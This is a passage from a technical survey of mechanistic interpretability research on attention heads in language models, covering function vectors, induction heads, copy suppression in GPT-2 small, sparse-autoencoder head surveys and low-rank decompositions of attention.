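The ten heads are the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ. Todd and colleagues tested a vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over six tasks: opposites, capital letters, capital cities, French translations, past tenses and plurals.

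| Model | Heads in the vector | Shuffled examples, without and with the vector | No examples, without and with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 10 of 448 | 39.1, 90.8 | 5.5, 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | 50 of 2,816 | 32.5, 90.7 | 6.7, 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 100 of 5,120 | 52.3, 96.5 | 8.2, 83.8 |

These percentages cover only words the model gets right when it sees ten correct examples, though including the others made little difference. On 34 further tasks, adding the vectors to prompts without examples brought accuracy to 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2. The vectors had little effect in GPT-J on a few tasks, including synonyms and judging whether a film review is positive.

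The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never continues "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x, but adding the vector for opposites made it do so 67.7% of the time.

The selected heads seem to indicate which task to perform, and later parts of the model perform it. Todd and colleagues give two reasons to think a function vector does more than raise the scores of suitable words. First, adding a fixed vector to word embeddings could not produce antonyms. If adding it to "big" gave "small", adding it to "small" would have to give "big", so adding it twice would change nothing, which is possible only if the vector is zero. Second, function vectors stop working when added in late layers, where a vector that directly raised the scores of the right words would still work.

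Function vectors are good evidence that a set of heads can carry a task from one prompt to another, but weaker evidence about any one head, because no single head in GPT-J raised the probability of the correct answer by more than about 0.05. Which heads are selected also depends on the method. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads without patching, by how far their output on a task's prompts differs from their average output on ordinary text.

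The method doesn't work everywhere. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) finds that effective vectors tend to come only from the colon just before the answer, and reports no success getting them to work in Google's Gemma 3 models when the prompt has no examples.

### Induction heads or function-vector heads

Induction heads could also help a model learn from examples. Three of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues selected in GPT-J have fairly high prefix-matching scores, between 0.31 and 0.56. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested which of the two kinds of head matters more. They studied 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

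They scored every head for induction on repeated random tokens, and for its function-vector effect with the shuffled-prompt procedure. They then took the top 2% on each score, which is about 20 heads in the largest Pythia model they used. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores are related. In most models, the heads in each group scored higher on the other group's measure than 90% to 95% of all heads.

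This correlation complicates ablation, because removing the best induction heads can also remove heads that carry the task. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran a second version of the ablation, in which they removed induction heads but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, then removed function-vector heads but kept the top 2% of induction heads. They replaced between 1% and 20% of each model's heads with their average outputs, and tested the model on 19 tasks that they had not used to select the heads.

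Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy, even when the top induction heads stayed in place. Removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads had little effect. In models with more than a billion parameters, it reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads did. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

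This seems to contradict Olsson and colleagues, but they measured in-context learning by how much a model's predictions improve over the course of a text, while Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on a new item after ten examples. When Yin and Steinhardt used Olsson and colleagues' measure, the result reversed in models with at least 345 million parameters, where removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, though the difference was smaller in larger models.

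The comparison favours function-vector heads because the researchers selected them for their effect on answers to prompts with examples, but selected induction heads for where they attend in random text. One would therefore expect function-vector heads to matter more on prompts with examples, even for new tasks. The second version of the ablation leaves in place the heads that score highly on both measures, so it doesn't show that models can learn from examples without any induction.

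The training history suggests a closer connection between induction heads and function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, and those scores later fell. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

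Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the later function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, function-vector heads may be polysemantic and still perform induction alongside other functions, which would lower their induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still greatly reduces the model's performance.

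### Four claims about a head

Function vectors come from heads that researchers selected for their effect in other prompts. Most role names rest on different evidence, such as ablation, and the heads behind them may not pass the same test. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, a preprint, separates four claims that researchers often treat as one:

| Claim | Test |
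|---|---|
| Necessity | Removing the head damages the behaviour |
| Decodability | A simple classifier can identify the task from the head's output |
| Same-prompt repair | After ablation, putting the head's original output back into the same prompt repairs the damage |
| Cross-prompt transfer | Inserting the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different computation moves the answer towards the original computation |

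Quirke tested these claims on instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered five kinds of task: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. To find necessary heads, he set the output of one head at a time to zero, as Bair and colleagues do, and ranked heads by how much more this hurt performance on one kind of task than on any other.

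A classifier that assigned each output of the selected heads to the nearest class average identified the kind of task in 76% to 93% of cases. However, randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the tasks at least as well, so decoding accuracy did little to distinguish the selected heads from the others.

Restoring a removed head's output at different points in the same prompt can show when the head matters. On arithmetic prompts in Qwen, restoring L23H12 while the model read the question repaired only 2% of the damage from removing it, but restoring it at the answer repaired all of the damage. L23H12 therefore helps produce the answer and is unlikely to carry the requested operation. Removing it also caused about as many wrong answers on other tasks, mostly clock times, as on arithmetic.

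### Repair without transfer

Clock arithmetic in Qwen is the best example of one of these claims being true while another is false. Each prompt is a question about what time it is some number of hours before or after another time. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other kind of task was 0.486 nats.

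L0H0 ranked first among the five. Quirke removed it, then restored its original output at positions in the question, which repaired 82% of the damage. Restoring it at the answer repaired only 6%. So L0H0 is needed while the model processes the question, which is when one would expect a head to detect whether to add or subtract.

To test whether L0H0 carries the operation, Quirke took the head's output from an addition question and inserted it into the model's run on a matching subtraction question. For example, the first question might ask for the time three hours after 2:00 and the second for the time three hours before 2:00. If L0H0 carries the operation, the model's answer to the second question should move from 11:00 towards 5:00.

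Inserting the head's output raised the log-probability of the first question's answer by 1.209 nats, making it about 3.4 times as likely. But the source question's answer rose even more, by 1.338 nats, in a control where both questions asked for the same operation. Answers in impossible formats also became more likely. The head's output evidently carries a good deal of information about its source prompt, but the test gives no evidence that it carries addition in particular. Moving the outputs of all five heads together gave the same pattern, with a rise of 1.328 nats against 1.600 for the control.

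This result is less surprising given that L0H0 is in the first layer, where it reads only token embeddings. It can pass on the words and numbers in a question, but it can't use the results of earlier computation. Replacing its output throughout the question would copy over the source prompt's numbers as well as the word "after".

Most other heads that passed the repair test had no useful effect when their outputs were moved into a different prompt. The table shows the heads that matter most while the model processes the question. Repair can slightly exceed 100% when restoring a head makes the model perform better than it did before the ablation.

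| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired in the same prompt | Change in the source answer after transfer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | L0H0 | 82% | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | L8H11 | 95% | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparison | L6H4 | 104% | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | L8H1 | 95% | +0.126 |

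Moving L8H1's output into a different prompt raised the source answer by 0.236 nats relative to the correct answer, but a control that kept the requested comparison the same raised it by 0.279 nats.

These results show that a head can pass the first three tests and fail the fourth, but not how common this is. Only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations received the full transfer test with matched controls. Each kind of task had only 25 items in a fixed template, and the transfer results for heads have no confidence intervals.

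It is also unclear whether the test would have detected a computation if a head did carry one. In the first of two sensitivity checks, Quirke added a function vector to a Qwen prompt that didn't specify the task, which raised success on comparisons from 26.7% to 80%. But the same vector had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite comparison, and all the failed transfers were into prompts that already named a different computation.

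The second check used a two-layer model trained on addition and subtraction. In one of three training runs, changing the residual stream made the model give the other operation's answer 94% of the time, compared with at most 33% for random changes of the same size. In the other two runs, no compact signal for the operation formed, so there was nothing to detect. Neither check involved moving an attention head's output in a large model against an explicit instruction, so Quirke doesn't conclude that the heads carry no operation.

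### Roles that depend on context

A head could also fail the transfer test because it plays its role only in certain contexts. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, the duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position of the repeated name. That information would be useless in a question about clock times, but a failed transfer there would be no reason to doubt the heads' role in sentences about John and Mary. A failed transfer is much stronger evidence against the claim that a head carries out a general operation such as addition than against a claim about what it contributes to one kind of sentence.

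Even function vectors depend on the prompts they are extracted from. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted them from four Llama and Qwen models using open-ended prompts in English, open-ended prompts in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, such as opposites, vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts pointed in nearly unrelated directions.

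They then added the vectors to prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two French translations. For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B normally gave a French translation. Adding a vector for opposites from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The heads had also carried the format of the answer, so the vector from French examples instead raised the probability of the beginnings of French words for the opposite, and the one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

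Opiełka and colleagues found heads that depend less on format by choosing those whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same. Vectors from these heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in all three formats. These vectors generally had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched, and they did little in prompts without examples. In each model, the top 20 heads from the two methods had at most four in common. So the heads that represent a relation most consistently are mostly different from those with the largest effect on the answer.

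Differences in context are a weaker explanation for the failures in clock arithmetic, because Quirke matched the two questions in template, possible answers and answer format. If L0H0 helps select addition only in questions of this kind, moving its output into the second question should still have worked. A better defence of the head's role is that it doesn't act alone. The word "before" was still in the question, where every other head could read it, and replacing one head's output may not be enough to outweigh the others. Moving the outputs of larger groups of heads would test this.

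A role that depends on context can still be tested if the researcher states the context in advance. In that context, moving the head's output into a different prompt should change the answer in the way the role implies, and by more than matched controls do. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small come close to this standard, since moving their outputs between sentences about John and Mary can reverse the model's choice of name.

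## Checking a head against ordinary text

Sentences about John and Mary are a tiny part of the text GPT-2 small was trained to predict. A head that matters for these sentences may do something unrelated on other text, or its role in them may be one case of a broader function. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* criticises the usual practice of choosing a task, finding the heads that matter for it and naming them after it. Kamath and colleagues warn that their labels describe a head's role on the prompt they studied, and that they don't expect the head to play only that role elsewhere. To find out what a head does in general, researchers have to examine it on text like the model's training data.

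### L10H7 as a copy-suppression head

As a negative name mover, L10H7 lowers the score of the correct name, and it's hard to see why training would produce a head that only makes the right answer less likely. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain this as one case of a general behaviour with three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a token that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
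2. L10H7 attends from "and" to the earlier "love".
3. L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for other tokens, such as "war".

In the sentence about John and Mary, the name movers predict "Mary", which also appears earlier, so L10H7 lowers the score for "Mary" even though it is correct. The same account explains why L10H7 has a high induction score on repeated random tokens. The induction heads predict the token that came next the first time, and L10H7 attends to that token and suppresses it. L10H7 may therefore have the same role in both cases.

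McDougall and colleagues tested this on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of predictions where L10H7 had the greatest effect, which accounted for half of its total benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, a single earlier token was among the model's ten most likely predictions just before L10H7, among the two tokens L10H7 attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits L10H7 lowered most. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", L10H7 lowers the logit for "Adobe", and the correct next word is "passwords".

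They also checked the head's weights with token-to-token tables, using the output of the first MLP layer instead of the raw embeddings because it represents tokens better in this model. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowers most. The exceptions include many function words, such as "of" and "the". On real text, when L10H7 gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.2% of cases.

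McDougall and colleagues tested the QK circuit by using the unembedding vector of a predicted token as the query. In 95.7% of cases, the key with the highest score was the one for that same token. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so a head that attends to copies of the current token might produce a similar result. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the current token as the query, and the match was much weaker.

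Copy suppression also accounts for part of the self-repair in the indirect-object task, because L10H7 has less to suppress when the name movers are removed. L10H7 and L11H10 together supplied 39% of the compensation by later heads. Backup heads supplied most of the rest, by a different mechanism.

### How much of L10H7 this explains

To measure how much of L10H7's effect the description accounts for, McDougall and colleagues built a simplified version of the head that could only suppress copies. It kept what the head moved from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. For each of the kept tokens, it used only the part of the output that lowered that token's own logit.

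They then compared the model's predictions with those of the original using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical:

```
effect explained = 1 − (average divergence with the simplified head) / (average divergence with the head's direct effect removed)
```

If removing the head's direct effect produced an average divergence of 0.10 and the simplified head one of 0.02, the description would explain 80% of the effect. The actual figure was 76.9%, but other versions of the test gave very different results:

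| Version of the test | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Both restrictions | 76.9% |
| Restricting only what the head writes | 81.1% |
| Restricting only which tokens it draws on | 95.2% |
| Both, measured by the average change in loss | 82% |
| Both, measured by the average size of the change in loss | 45% |
| Attention recalculated from predictions alone | 25% |
| The same, with related words and a correction for each token | 61% |

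The 45% means that on individual predictions, the simplified head still changed the loss by 55% as much as removing the head did. KL divergence gives little weight to tokens the model assigns low probability, but the loss depends only on the token that actually comes next, even if its probability was low. L10H7 also hurts almost as many predictions as it helps, though it reduces the loss on average.

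The last two rows show a harder test. The simplified head used L10H7's real attention weights for the tokens it kept, rather than calculated ones. When McDougall and colleagues calculated attention only from how strongly the model was predicting each token, they recovered 25% of the effect. Many of the worst failures involved capitalised words, which suggests that the calculation missed cases of copy suppression rather than a separate function. The calculation improved when they included related words and fitted two extra numbers for each token in the vocabulary.

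Related words matter because L10H7 often suppresses several forms of a word at once. In 42% of the cases examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but wasn't first. The most suppressed token was usually a variant of it, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

The 76.9% should also be compared with other heads' scores rather than with zero. When McDougall and colleagues applied the restrictions to other heads in the last three layers, many scored above 50%, although none scored as high as L10H7. The figure therefore can't mean that copy suppression alone makes up 76.9% of the head's behaviour. The evidence that copy suppression is L10H7's main role is still strong, because the tests on the head's weights and on ordinary text agree.

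### Surveying all 144 heads

McDougall and colleagues studied one head in detail, while Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined every head in GPT-2 small much more briefly. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned list. Researchers interpret each feature by looking at the texts where it is active. One feature in GPT-2 small is active after numbers in a sequence and raises the score of "17" when "16" came before.

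Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each attention layer, on the result vectors of its 12 heads joined end to end. A feature is therefore a list of 768 numbers, with 64 for each head. To estimate how much of a feature comes from head k, they compared the lengths of these 12 pieces:

```
share of head k = ‖d_k‖ / (‖d_0‖ + ‖d_1‖ + … + ‖d_11‖)
```

In a layer with two heads of width 2, the feature (0.96, 0, 0, 0.28) has a piece of length 0.96 in head 0 and a piece of length 0.28 in head 1. Head 0 gets a share of 0.96/1.24, or 77%, and head 1 gets 23%. Training one autoencoder on the whole layer lets a feature draw on several heads, which training a separate autoencoder for each head would not.

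For each head, they took the ten features with the highest shares and looked for a common theme. The table compares their findings with role names from earlier studies.

| Head | Earlier role name | Theme among its top features |
|---|---|---|
| L4H11 | Previous-token | Previous token, in all ten |
| L0H5 | Duplicate-token | Duplicate token, in nine of ten |
| L9H9 | Name mover | Copying, usually of names, with some induction |
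| L4H7 | Identity | Weak or unusual duplicate-token behaviour |
| L10H1 | Backup name mover | Physical or spatial properties, such as "up" or "hard" |
| L10H6 | Backup name mover | Official titles |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | Completing capital letters |

The first three role names hold up well on ordinary text. The result for L0H5 also supports listing it as a duplicate-token head in place of L0H10, as Yamagiwa and colleagues do. The backup name movers hold up poorly, which makes sense because researchers identified them by what they did after other heads had been removed. Official titles fit the political words that Yamagiwa and colleagues associated with L10H6. L10H7 was the top contributor to a feature that suppresses an earlier token, which is further evidence that the head performs copy suppression.

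The autoencoders give an incomplete picture of each layer. In samples of 30 features per layer, Kissane and colleagues could interpret 80% on average, but only 60% in layer 8. Replacing a layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved between 76% and 99% of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions. The ranking also favours features that come mostly from one head, so it can miss a head's contribution to work shared by several heads.

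### Following up the survey

The survey was more useful for generating hypotheses that Kissane and colleagues could test without autoencoders. For example, the top features of L5H1 and L5H5 suggested two kinds of induction. L5H5 needs only one matching token, whereas L5H1 mostly responds when at least two tokens in a row match, as when "A B" recurs after an earlier "A B C".

On random tokens, L5H1's induction score rose from below 0.3 with a one-token match to above 0.7 with longer matches. L5H5 already scored 0.7 with a one-token match. Kissane and colleagues then took longer matches in real text and replaced a token so that only one still matched. L5H1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5 still scored 0.43. This difference between the heads is one answer to why a model has several induction heads that look redundant, though the evidence covers only two heads in one model.

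Wang and colleagues found that induction and duplicate-token heads in the indirect-object circuit supply the position of the repeated name, but they did not establish how the model represents that position. Features in layer 5 suggested that the model represents it by whether the name came before or after "and" in "Mary and John".

To test this, Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from other sentences. Those sentences had different names and extra text that shifted every position, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model retained 93% of the logit difference, relative to a baseline with those outputs set to zero. It retained 43% when the other sentences differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and". A study using the same templates throughout would have had trouble separating these possibilities, because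 "and" always stood between the names.

### How many heads are polysemantic

A polysemantic head performs several unrelated behaviours. Kissane and colleagues confirmed one case, L10H2, which Wang and colleagues list as a backup name mover. Its top features suggested that it repeats digits, as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8", and predicts the random characters in web links. When Kissane and colleagues removed the heads in layer 10 one at a time, removing L10H2 had the largest effect on both tasks.

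For the other heads, their estimate comes from how closely the top ten features were related:

| Top ten features | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related except one or two | 8 | 5.5% |
| In two clear groups | 4 | 2.7% |
| More varied | 118 | 81.9% |

Kissane and colleagues conclude that at least 90% of heads are polysemantic, counting every head outside the first row. Allowing one or two exceptions lowers the figure to 85%. They describe their estimate as a lower bound because ten features may all come from a head's most prominent role and miss the others. But the estimate could also be too high, because an autoencoder can learn misleading features and because whether two features are related depends on how broadly the annotator describes them.

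L5H10 illustrates this difficulty. All of its top features track the subject of a text and raise the scores of related words. The annotator classified it as polysemantic because some of the subjects were unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that it could also count as a general "context" head. The survey therefore shows that few heads in GPT-2 small fit a narrow description, but doesn't provide a reliable count of heads with several functions.

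### Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

Luger and colleagues' tool, HeadVis, lets researchers look at a head in a larger model across many texts. Luger and colleagues released code that displays the passages where a head is most active, its attention patterns and measures such as its induction score. HeadVis can also explain an attention score using features. Kamath and colleagues' method writes the residual vectors at both positions as sums of features, so the score becomes a sum over pairs:

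```
score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (f_i × QK circuit × f_jᵀ) + terms for what the features miss
```

Here a_i is the strength of feature f_i at the attending position, and b_j is the strength of f_j at the attended position. The largest terms show which combinations of features make the head attend there, but not why it gives less attention to other positions, which also depends on the softmax.

Luger and colleagues used the tool to study four heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. One is an induction head that matches sounds. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't appeared before. The largest term pairs a feature for the sound at the end of "gleam" with one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, just as a literal induction head copies a token. Other heads match words across languages or match opposites. The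 usual induction score misses these matches because it counts only exact ones.

The second head came from earlier work on how the model decides where to break a line. It attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps measure the line's width. On general text, it also attends between the pieces of a long word, such as from "ability" to "interpret", and between the pieces of a year, such as from "776" to "1" in 1776.

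Luger and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The three behaviours, which together covered most of the examples, formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. This is good evidence that the head is polysemantic, though directions with a lot of variation may not affect attention. A more direct test would split the head into three that each perform one behaviour and together reproduce the original.

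Even this head was harder to describe than it first appeared. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986, although its examples and features had suggested a range of 1000 to 1999.

The third head helps answer multiple-choice questions. Kamath and colleagues found that heads of this kind attend to the correct option because a "correct answer" feature is active there. None of the passages where this head was most active contained a multiple-choice question. Some were other cases where the model was about to repeat something from earlier in the text. The head's activations formed one continuous cloud instead of clusters.

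To see whether the head treats these cases alike, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through its key matrix and found that features for other kinds of relevant content ended up nearby, though they had pointed in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream. For the line-width head, the features closest to a year feature were all about years. This comparison is better than an annotator's judgement of what belongs together because it measures similarity using the head's own weights. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general function, but they checked only a handful of examples.

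### The foreign city

The fourth head attends between places and people, but its examples had no obvious pattern. Luger and colleagues wrote sentences to test it and noticed that it attended more to items that didn't belong. For example, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić had played for Real Madrid.

They then generated 185 sentences that each list five cities and claim all are in one country, when one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other. Picking a city at random would select the foreign one 20% of the time.

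The head's queries and keys explain the result. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. After subtracting averages, Luger and colleagues found a mean similarity of −0.47 between a country's query and the keys of its own cities, and of +0.01 with the keys of foreign cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so the query and key matrices reverse the sign. The head gives low scores to the country's own cities, and the softmax then gives more attention to the foreign city, which the head apparently doesn't need to recognise.

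The results on ordinary text were less clear. Some passages where the head was active had nothing to do with places, and others mentioned places from only one region. In the passage about the trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", where an earlier head had written information about Zambia. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced that attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as expected. But substituting the other 51 African countries gave a median attention of only 0.27, so being a different country explains only part of the original 0.87. The controlled sentences establish a real mechanism, but Luger and colleagues think it is only part of what the head does with places.

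### Selected examples and vague descriptions

In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced that HeadVis is now available for many more models, with pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on the interpretability website Neuronpedia. The pages make it easy to look at a head's strongest examples, but these are a biased sample of what the head does.

A head might give 0.95 of its attention to matching brackets on 1% of tokens, and 0.4 to the subject of the sentence on another 20%. A list of its 100 strongest examples might contain only brackets, although the head gives far more of its total attention to subjects. Sampling from the whole range of activity would reveal the second behaviour. McDougall and colleagues similarly measured L10H7's effect on all predictions, as well as on the 5% where it mattered most. Their simplified head explained 88.1%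 of the effect in the top 1% of predictions but 76.9% overall, so judging it only on the strongest cases would have made the description look better than it is.

The choice of text also affects how a head appears to behave. Lin and Chanin used the Pile, a general text collection, for every model, including those trained to follow instructions. A head that mainly tracks the turns of a conversation could look inactive or confusing on this text.

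Better sampling doesn't help if a description is too vague to be proved wrong. "Attends to relevant content that the model is about to repeat" fits every example Luger and colleagues examined for the answer-selection head, but almost any token could be called relevant once the head has attended to it. Luger and colleagues say they lack a description precise enough to test. A person or another model could use such a description to predict where the head will attend in new passages, then count the errors. McDougall and colleagues' three conditions for copy suppression are precise enough for this, and 20% of their sample failed to meet them.

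## Smaller, larger and different units than the head

Some heads are hard to describe briefly, even after researchers have studied them on ordinary text. Luger and colleagues consider three possible reasons. The head may do several unrelated things. A behaviour may depend on several heads, so that no single head shows it clearly. Or the head may do one thing that takes too many dimensions to describe, in which case a better choice of unit might not help.

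### Heads that do several things

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common mixed heads are. It sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into twelve kinds of operation, using passages from four novels and excluding attention sinks. For the median head, the largest operation accounted for less than a quarter of this attention. But the result depends on the categories, because a head with a single function, such as always attending to whatever the model is about to repeat, could still divide its attention among several of them.

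Polysemantic heads also differ from polysemantic MLP neurons. Suppose a neuron responds to both French text and academic citations. It writes along a single direction, say (1, 1), so its output alone doesn't determine which of the two occurred. Later layers can distinguish them only by using the outputs of other neurons as well. Researchers call this sharing of features among neurons superposition.

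A single head can keep two behaviors distinct because its output is a vector. For example, it could write (1, 0) when it attends from one line break to another and (0, 1) when it attends between the pieces of a long word. A later layer that reads only the first number would then respond only to line breaks. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic with or without superposition, but they have not determined which is true of the line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5.

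Dividing that head into three narrower heads should be enough if there is no superposition. With superposition, other heads would also carry parts of the same behaviours, so splitting one head would recover only fragments of them.

### Singular directions inside a head

Singular value decomposition offers a way to split a head without training new parts. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple ones:

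```
QK circuit = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …
```

Each term matches one direction at the attending token (u) with one direction at the attended token (v), and σ is the strength of the match. The u directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the v directions. In head 0 of the toy layer, the score 2aa′ + db′ has two terms, with strengths 2 and 1. When position 2 attends to itself, the first term adds 2 to the score and the second adds 1.

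Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, applied this to every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small. They gave each direction a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that scales its strength, and trained the masks to use as few directions as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. They used three tasks: the sentences about John and Mary, choosing a later year than one in the prompt, and choosing between "he" and "she". The last column appears to show how often the reduced model gave the same answer as the full one.

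| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, full and reduced model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.79, 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Later year | 95.2% | 0.23 | – | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.86 |

The reduced models are fairly faithful on two of the tasks. The low exact match for years may be partly because many years are acceptable answers. But 9% of GPT-2 small's roughly 37,000 directions would still be more than 3,000, about as many as the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit contain. The two aren't directly comparable, because that circuit also keeps every MLP layer whole, but a smaller unit doesn't necessarily give a shorter description.

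The team also examined the name mover L9H6, which they write as 9.6, and named three directions in its QK circuit:

- The first gives a very high score to the first token of the text and little to any other.
- The seventh separates names from actions. Names scored 3.52 on average, and words such as "went" and "gave" scored −4.44.
- The 28th favours names, especially at their first mention. "Kevin" scored 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second.

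These directions may be parts of one function, since telling names from verbs and picking out names are both useful for moving names. Their labels are also only approximate. The word "and" scored between 2.92 and 3.85 on the direction for names, higher than the second "Kevin". In L10H0, a direction labelled as favouring the correct name did so in only 54% to 59% of cases.

The evidence is stronger for directions in OV circuits. On the pronoun task, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi selected gender-related directions in several heads and replaced their strengths with the averages from prompts about the opposite gender. This changed 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the strength of the directions raised these figures to 100% and 67%, and multiplying it by five reversed every prediction. The directions therefore influence the choice of pronoun, but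 swapping in the opposite gender's average values was not enough to reverse every prediction.

A direction's strength in the weights is a poor guide to its importance. The leading direction in L11H7 has a large σ and promotes feminine words, but it was about equally active in male and female prompts, and its mask fell almost to zero. A head's functions also may not lie along perpendicular directions, and if two functions use overlapping directions, singular value decomposition can't give each its own term.

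### Virtual heads and groups of heads

Value composition suggests treating two heads as a larger unit, a virtual attention head, when the later head passes on what the earlier one moved. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the previous token, and a head in a later layer does the same with a weight of 0.8. Together they move information from two tokens back with a weight of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, although neither head attends to that token.

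The main difficulty is the number of possible virtual heads. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and chains can be longer than two. Since a chain can pass through any one of the 12 heads in each layer or skip the layer, there are about 23 trillion routes (13^12 − 1), including those through a single head. Virtual heads are also hard to remove. Ablating either head also removes everything else that head does, so a researcher has to use path patching to change only what the later head reads through its values.

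Removing all value composition from Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model barely changed its loss, so their experiment gives little reason to prefer this unit. The result may not apply to larger models, which have far more opportunities for value composition.

In grouped-query attention, the set of heads that share keys and values can be treated as another larger unit. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, four query heads of width 128 share one value matrix. Together they can read at most 128 directions at the tokens they attend to, rather than the 512 that four separate value matrices would allow. But each head has its own output matrix, so together they can still write to as many as 512 dimensions. The group is the natural unit for an experiment that changes a shared key or value, but its heads may have different functions.

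### Low-rank sparse attention

Another approach is to train a replacement for the attention layer, made of units that are easier to understand. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such replacement, called low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. It is trained to predict the original layer's output from the same input.

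Each Lorsa unit has an attention pattern, like an ordinary head, but reads only one direction r and writes only one direction w. At each position, the layer uses only the K most active units:

```
activity of unit h at position i = Σ_j (attention from i to j) × (r_h · residual vector at j)
output at position i             = Σ (activity of unit h) × w_h, over the K most active units
```

In Pythia-160M, the replacement has about 6,000 units in place of each layer's 12 heads, with 64 active at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, it has about 32,000 in place of each layer's 32 heads, with 128 active. Separate full-width query and key matrices for every unit would take too many parameters, so groups of units share them. The roughly 6,000 units in a Pythia layer share 96 QK circuits.

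Lorsa left 11.2% to 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained when it learned its own query and key weights, and 12.4% when those weights were fixed to the original heads' values. Learning new attention patterns therefore helped, but Lorsa could reconstruct most of the output with the original ones.

To compare Lorsa's units with features from sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe both and then predict their activity from the descriptions. In 24 comparisons across layers, Lorsa scored higher in six and lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15.

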